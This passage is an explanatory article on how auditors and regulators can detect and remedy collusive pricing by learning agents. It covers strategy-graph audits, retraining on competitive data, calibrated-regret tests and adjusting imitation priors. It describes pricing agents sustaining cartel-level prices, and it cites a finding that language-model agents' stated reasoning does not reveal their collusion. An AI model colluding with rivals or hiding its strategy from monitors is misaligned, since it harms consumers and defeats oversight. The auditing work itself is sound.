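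Some auditors may be able to query frozen agents but have no demand data. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes recording what each agent would charge after every combination of last-round prices, then mapping where each combination leads. When sellers punish price cuts temporarily, many routes back to the high price pass through the same low-price combination. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents, three measures of this pattern had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with the collusion index.

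This method detects only punishment, so it would miss a purely anchored price. The map doesn't record how high any price is. Two hotels that always charge a cartel's rate produce the same map as two that always charge the competitive rate, because in both cases every combination of prices leads directly to a single point.

### Retrain on competitive prices

In the fifth test, the auditor keeps the market and β the same but fits the prior to prices from a competitive period, a competitive market or simulated competitive sellers. Any difference in the agents' prices then comes from the change in training data. The auditor has to retrain every agent that used the suspect data, because one anchored hotel can keep its rivals' prices up.

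Next, the auditor removes the penalty from both groups and lets them learn. The table gives hypothetical results for four markets. In each, the competitive rate is 100, the monopoly rate is 150 and a former cartel charged 140.

| Hypothetical market | Cartel record, penalty on | Cartel record, penalty removed | Competitive record, penalty removed | Profit change from best undercutting plan | Type of price |
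|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 | 101 | 101 | not needed | Anchored |
| B | 138 | 136 | 135 | −5% | Self-enforcing |
| C | 138 | 136 | 102 | +12% | Start-dependent |
| D | 138 | 136 | 102 | −5% | Self-enforcing and start-dependent |

In market B, the agents reach the high price from either record, so changing the data would not help. The auditor can tell markets C and D apart only by checking whether undercutting is profitable. It is profitable in C, so more experimenting might bring the price down. In D it is not, so the agents have good reason to keep the high price they learned from the cartel's record. Retraining all of them on competitive prices could still lead them to the low price.

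Real results would be less clear. For example, a rate that fell from 138 to 118 would be partly anchored. The auditor would also have to repeat each test many times, because the same starting policy can lead to different prices by chance.

### Why matching the market cannot be the pass mark

An auditor needs to know whether the market's prices were competitive in the first place. Checking whether an agent's prices resemble the market's doesn't show this, because an agent that perfectly copied a cartel would pass. Zhu and Chang mainly judged their agents this way, and a developer might prefer the check because it is simpler.

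Sellers can collude even when each one's prices match a competitive market's price distribution. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that bidders can coordinate without changing how often any of them makes each bid. Suppose two bidders in an auction each spread their bids evenly between 0 and 1. The winning bid averages 2/3 if they bid independently, but only 1/2 if they always bid the same amount. Similarly, if two hotels each spread their prices evenly between 0 and 1, guests who always book the cheaper one pay 1/3 on average when the prices are independent and 1/2 when they are always equal. Testing one hotel's price distribution cannot distinguish these two cases, so an auditor must compare sellers' prices with each other.

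*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that reading the stated reasoning of agents built on language models is not a sufficient safeguard either.

### Auditing the profit an agent passes up

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that needs neither the agent's code nor its rivals' data. It measures calibrated regret, another name for the swap regret mentioned earlier. For each price a seller used, the auditor asks how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other price every time instead:

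calibrated regret = sum over prices of [share of rounds at that price × average gain from its best replacement].

The seller must record the price it posted in each round, how much it sold, and the probabilities from which it drew the price. The probabilities let the auditor estimate what other prices would have earned. If a hotel charges 140 on a random 20% of days, the auditor counts sales on those days five times, so that they stand in for the other days. An agent trained with a KL penalty already produces these probabilities, so recording them should be easy.

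The original audit required the seller to have some chance of charging every price in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops that requirement. If the seller had no chance of charging a price, the auditor pessimistically assumes it would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller might have charged, or to every customer if there was no lower one. An agent therefore can't pass merely because it never tried discounts and left no evidence of how they would have sold.

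The auditor then calculates regret for every plausible cost, takes the lowest result, adds a margin for sampling error and compares the total with a threshold. A pass means that the seller came close to maximizing its profit, given the demand it faced, for at least one plausible cost, but the market price may still not be competitive. For example, a hotel that charges 4.5 because its anchored rival charges 6 would pass, although the competitive price is 4. Prices are reliably competitive only if every seller passes and the cost estimates are right.

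A heavily penalised agent would usually fail this test. In the two-price market at β = 1, an agent trained on a record in which 90% of prices are high charges the high price 84.5% of the time and loses 0.5 each time. Its regret is 0.42 per round, about 15% of the 2.85 it earns when its rival behaves the same way. At β = 0.1 its regret is only 0.03, which might pass under a lenient threshold.

The audit doesn't show why an agent fails. Sellers that keep prices high by threatening each other also pass up 0.5 per round. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that one cannot distinguish, from the data, a seller that strategically commits to a high price from an "ignorant seller" that doesn't know better, and counts both as non-competitive. An agent can also fail by pricing too low, as Zhu and Chang's hotel did when it sometimes sold rooms at cost.

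Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller can fail their test without colluding, but argue that a profit-seeking firm has little legitimate reason to use an algorithm that doesn't optimise. This argument doesn't fully hold for imitation priors, because Zhu and Chang's hotel earned more with the prior than their revenue-only agents did. Still, a regulator could reasonably ask a developer to fix an agent that regularly passes up an obvious gain.

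Uncertain costs are a larger problem. In Hartline and colleagues' simulation, two Q-learning sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012, twice the example threshold. If the auditor had accepted a cost of 0.3 as plausible, the estimate would have been about 0.003 and the seller would have passed.

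The audit also needs a lot of data. Suppose a seller has seven prices, charges each at least 10% of the time, and sells at most one unit per round. By Hartline and colleagues' formula, it would take about 36 million rounds to distinguish regret of 5% of the top price from regret of 10% with 95% confidence. That is a cautious upper limit, but a hotel that sets one price a day would need almost 100,000 years to reach it. The method suits busy online marketplaces better. It also assumes a fixed cost per sale, whereas a hotel that sells a room today gives up the chance to sell it for more tomorrow.

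### Changing the prior

If the tests show that the prior is holding prices up, the most direct remedy is to train on competitive periods or markets. Developers can then keep the penalty and the steady pricing they wanted from it. But there may be no competitive period on record, and another town's rates reflect that town's costs and guests. Using only competitive data also leaves fewer examples of unusual situations, such as festival weekends. If costs fall later, even a prior learned from competitive prices can keep prices too high.

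Older data help only if they come from before the cartel. A minimum age, like the 12-month rule in the RealPage settlement, can exclude the competitive year after a cartel ends. Old rates also reflect old costs, so the developer must adjust them for inflation and changes in demand. Choosing dates by what the auditor knows about competition at the time makes more sense than choosing them by age.

Another option is to subtract the estimated overcharge from the recorded prices. In the earlier example with bell-curve priors centred on 6, two anchored hotels charge 5.14 on average at β = 1, when the competitive price is 4. Subtracting the full overcharge of 2 lowers their average price to 4. Subtracting only 1 lowers it to 4.57, which removes half of the excess. Subtracting 3 lowers it to 3.43, which costs the hotels money. This remedy uses all the data, but it depends on the same cost and demand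 estimates as the first test. Subtracting a single amount also leaves the cartel's other behaviour in the data, including how its members responded to each other's prices.

Reducing β over time lets the agent start with sensible prices and gradually give more weight to its own profit. This could work well against an anchored price, but a start-dependent price might survive. It also risks the erratic pricing that the prior was meant to prevent. Without a prior, Zhu and Chang's first hotel always charged the lowest rate and earned 98.3 per room, about 10 less than with the prior. Zhu and Chang also tried adjusting β automatically and found no clear benefit over a fixed value, though their goal was to match the rival.

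A developer could lower β in steps and go back if the agent started pricing badly. To detect bad pricing, the developer should compare each agent's profit with the most it could earn against its rivals' current prices. That gap shrinks as competition returns and widens if the agent's pricing becomes erratic. A fall in revenue doesn't distinguish bad pricing from restored competition, because both cause it. In the two-price market, for example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 for both sellers cuts each one's profit from 2.85 to 2.06, even though both agents are pricing better than before.
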